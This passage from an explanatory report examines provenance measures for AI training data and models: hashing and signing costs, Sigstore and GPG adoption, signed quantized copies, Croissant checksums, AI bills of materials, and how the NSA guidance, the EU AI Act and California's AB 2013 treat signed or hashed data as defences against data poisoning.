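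Recording how each example changed takes more work. When an organisation permanently resizes, crops or flips an item, NSA and its partners recommend storing the result as a new entry and documenting the change. If a developer made three altered versions of every picture in LAION-2B-en, the record would grow from 2.3 billion entries to 9.2 billion.

### Why manual signing went little used

A signature takes milliseconds to compute, but someone has to create the key, keep it secret and replace it if it leaks. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes a manual method that uses GPG, an older encryption program. Users install GPG, create a key pair with their Hugging Face email address, upload the public key, and configure their version-control software to sign each change.

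Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in 2024 that few developers on Hugging Face used this method, though they gave no count. They thought the likely reasons were slower uploads and the ongoing work of managing keys, which they called "effortful and accident-prone".

Programmers have had longer to get used to signing, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59 per cent of the 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to software) it examined. Nearly 99 per cent of those signatures were of the type that GPG produces. People who sign tend to be well known or unusually careful about security, so the figure is a poor guide to what ordinary dataset publishers would do.

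A hosting site can do most of the work of attestation. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Authors uploaded their models in the usual way. Kaggle confirmed who they were and signed the models through Sigstore, so the authors had no keys to manage.

But the site signs whatever it receives, including files that malware altered before the upload. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as it is finished and adding a second attestation when it is published.

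### Adding provenance to an existing pipeline

Chaudhuri and colleagues say that organisations often think about provenance late and then find it hard to add to their training systems. They describe three ways to collect it. Engineers can add logging to the software that loads data and saves models, but this misses any job that reads files in another way. They can search low-level logs that record every file access, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model an entry refers to. They can also confine each job to a declared list of inputs, which gives the best record but works only if managers make every team comply.

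As a simpler first step, Google advises giving each dataset and model a unique identifier and never changing a version after releasing it. For ordinary software, Google made its build service sign everything by default, so engineers didn't have to change how they worked.

A curator can follow this advice with fairly little effort when planning a new dataset, but the information needed for an old one may be gone, as it is for LAION-400M's original images.

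### Who pays and who benefits

| Cost | Approximate size | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hashes | $320 for 7.6 petabytes, at five cents per core-hour | The curator, and each user who checks | Users |
| Storing hashes | 74 gigabytes for LAION-2B-en | The curator | Users, and anyone tracing poison later |
| Signing and key management | Milliseconds of computing, plus continuing care of the keys | The curator, or the website if it signs automatically | Users, and curators whom impostors might imitate |
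| Keeping full copies | 450 terabytes for CommonPool | The curator or host | Users, who avoid dead and altered links |
| Lost data | Two thirds of Conceptual Captions under a strict hash check | The user | People who rely on the user's model |
| Staff time | Highest for existing pipelines | The curator and the developer | The developer, once someone finds poison |
| Legal exposure | Varies with the content and the country | Whoever stores copies or signs claims | Rights holders, who can trace their work |

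The curator of a free dataset may do all the work of hashing and signing without earning anything from it. A developer who turns on the hash check loses data immediately. A website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle may be best placed to take on the work, since it can build the software once for all its users.

Good records can also create legal trouble. If a developer published a digest for every training file, a photographer could hash an original picture and look for a match. This works only if the files are identical, but a match would be strong evidence of copying. A company that expects copyright claims therefore has a reason to keep its records private. But Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that provenance can help developers avoid infringement by letting them exclude data they have no right to use.

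### Signed models

Model signing has at least one large adopter. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF standard. Kaggle's version was a prototype. Sigstore's free signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025.

Signing the original model doesn't help everyone who runs it. Many people use a quantized copy. Quantizing rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

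*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. As a result, an outsider couldn't use the published information to confirm that a copy came from the signed original.

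The copies were often reproducible. Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files exactly after supplying two missing details for four of the repositories. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of the problem.

Quantization can also involve a dataset, because the software may run the model on sample text to find which weights need the most precision. None of the standards Liu and Tsai examined requires a record linking the results of this step to the quantized model.

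### Signed datasets and checksums

Dataset signing has hardly begun. Curators on Hugging Face can sign their changes with GPG, and a few may use newer tools. For example, Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed* dataset there is tagged "sigstore-signed". There seems to be no public count of signed datasets.

Unsigned checksums are easier to find, partly because of Croissant, a standard format from the industry group MLCommons for describing datasets. The format has fields for a file's SHA-256 and MD5 checksums. Google Research announced that three widely used dataset collections, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, support it. Common Crawl has since adopted it, according to the ODI, a British data institute.

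A Croissant checksum covers whichever file the description lists. For an index dataset, that may be only the table of addresses, not the pictures.

Even when the checksum field is filled in, the value may be unusable. In an example based on a real image dataset, MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* gives a SHA-256 value with 32 hexadecimal digits. A SHA-256 digest has 64, so this value cannot match any file. It has the length of an MD5 digest, which suggests that someone put it in the wrong field. Software that checked the file against this value would have exposed the mistake at once.

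Croissant 1.1 added provenance that software can read and act on, as MLCommons (2026) announced. This gives curators a standard place to record where data came from, but they still have to collect the information.

### Bills of materials and disclosure by developers

An AI bill of materials can list a model's training datasets, but only if the developer has named them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found training datasets named in the metadata of 7.1 per cent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face.

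The share is higher among models with more than 100 downloads. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, automatically generated a bill of materials for each of 97,940 such models. About 39 per cent named a dataset. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the part covering datasets, limitations and risks averaged under 20 per cent.

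The researchers produced the bills of materials themselves, so these figures show how much information developers had published, not how many developers had adopted bills of materials. A dataset's name also doesn't identify the exact files a developer used, especially if the dataset is an index dataset.

A proposed internet standard would go further. Sharif wants it to cover signed attestations of training data as well as model weights. Liu and Tsai describe it as an individual draft, which means the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes such standards, hasn't adopted it.

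Google wrote in 2024 that it was starting to sign the provenance of its own models and hoped to add information about their training data. NVIDIA's signatures cover model files. No leading commercial developer appears to have published a signed list, or even a full set of hashes, for the training data of its main models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a poisoned page was in that data.

### Official advice and legal duties

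Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on training data requires developers to sign or hash their datasets. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends both but is not binding.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Signed or hashed data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from NSA and its partners, 2025 | Organisations that use AI, dataset curators and model developers | No | Recommends both |
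| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Doesn't mention either |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes | Requires a public summary of the training content |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Yes | Requires a public summary of the datasets |

Under the joint guidance, organisations should sign the original data and every revision, sign a dataset again when they take it in, and verify the certificate of the database that holds it before each training run. If that check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

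NSA and its partners also want signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. Sentry signs with ECDSA, a common method that a large enough quantum computer could break. ML-DSA, one of the replacements standardised in the United States, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes. A single signature for a whole dataset takes up little space, but separate signatures for every image in LAION-2B-en would take up 5.6 terabytes.

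The advice on certification is harder to carry out. The agencies say that curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. No curator could honestly promise this for billions of web pages. The agencies advise data users to require a weaker certificate that covers only *known* compromised material, and they want a similar one from model makers.

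The AI Act is law, but its requirements are more general. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It requires providers to take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but lets them choose which, so a provider could use signatures, filters or both. Article 10 also requires providers to track where their data came from. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

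Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for material they collected from the web, the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

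If an investigator finds poison on a large website, such a summary could show which developers collected data from it. It is less useful against an attacker who spreads 250 documents over many small sites, because most of those sites would probably fall outside the top 10 per cent. Even for a listed domain, the summary doesn't show which pages the developer collected or what they contained at the time.
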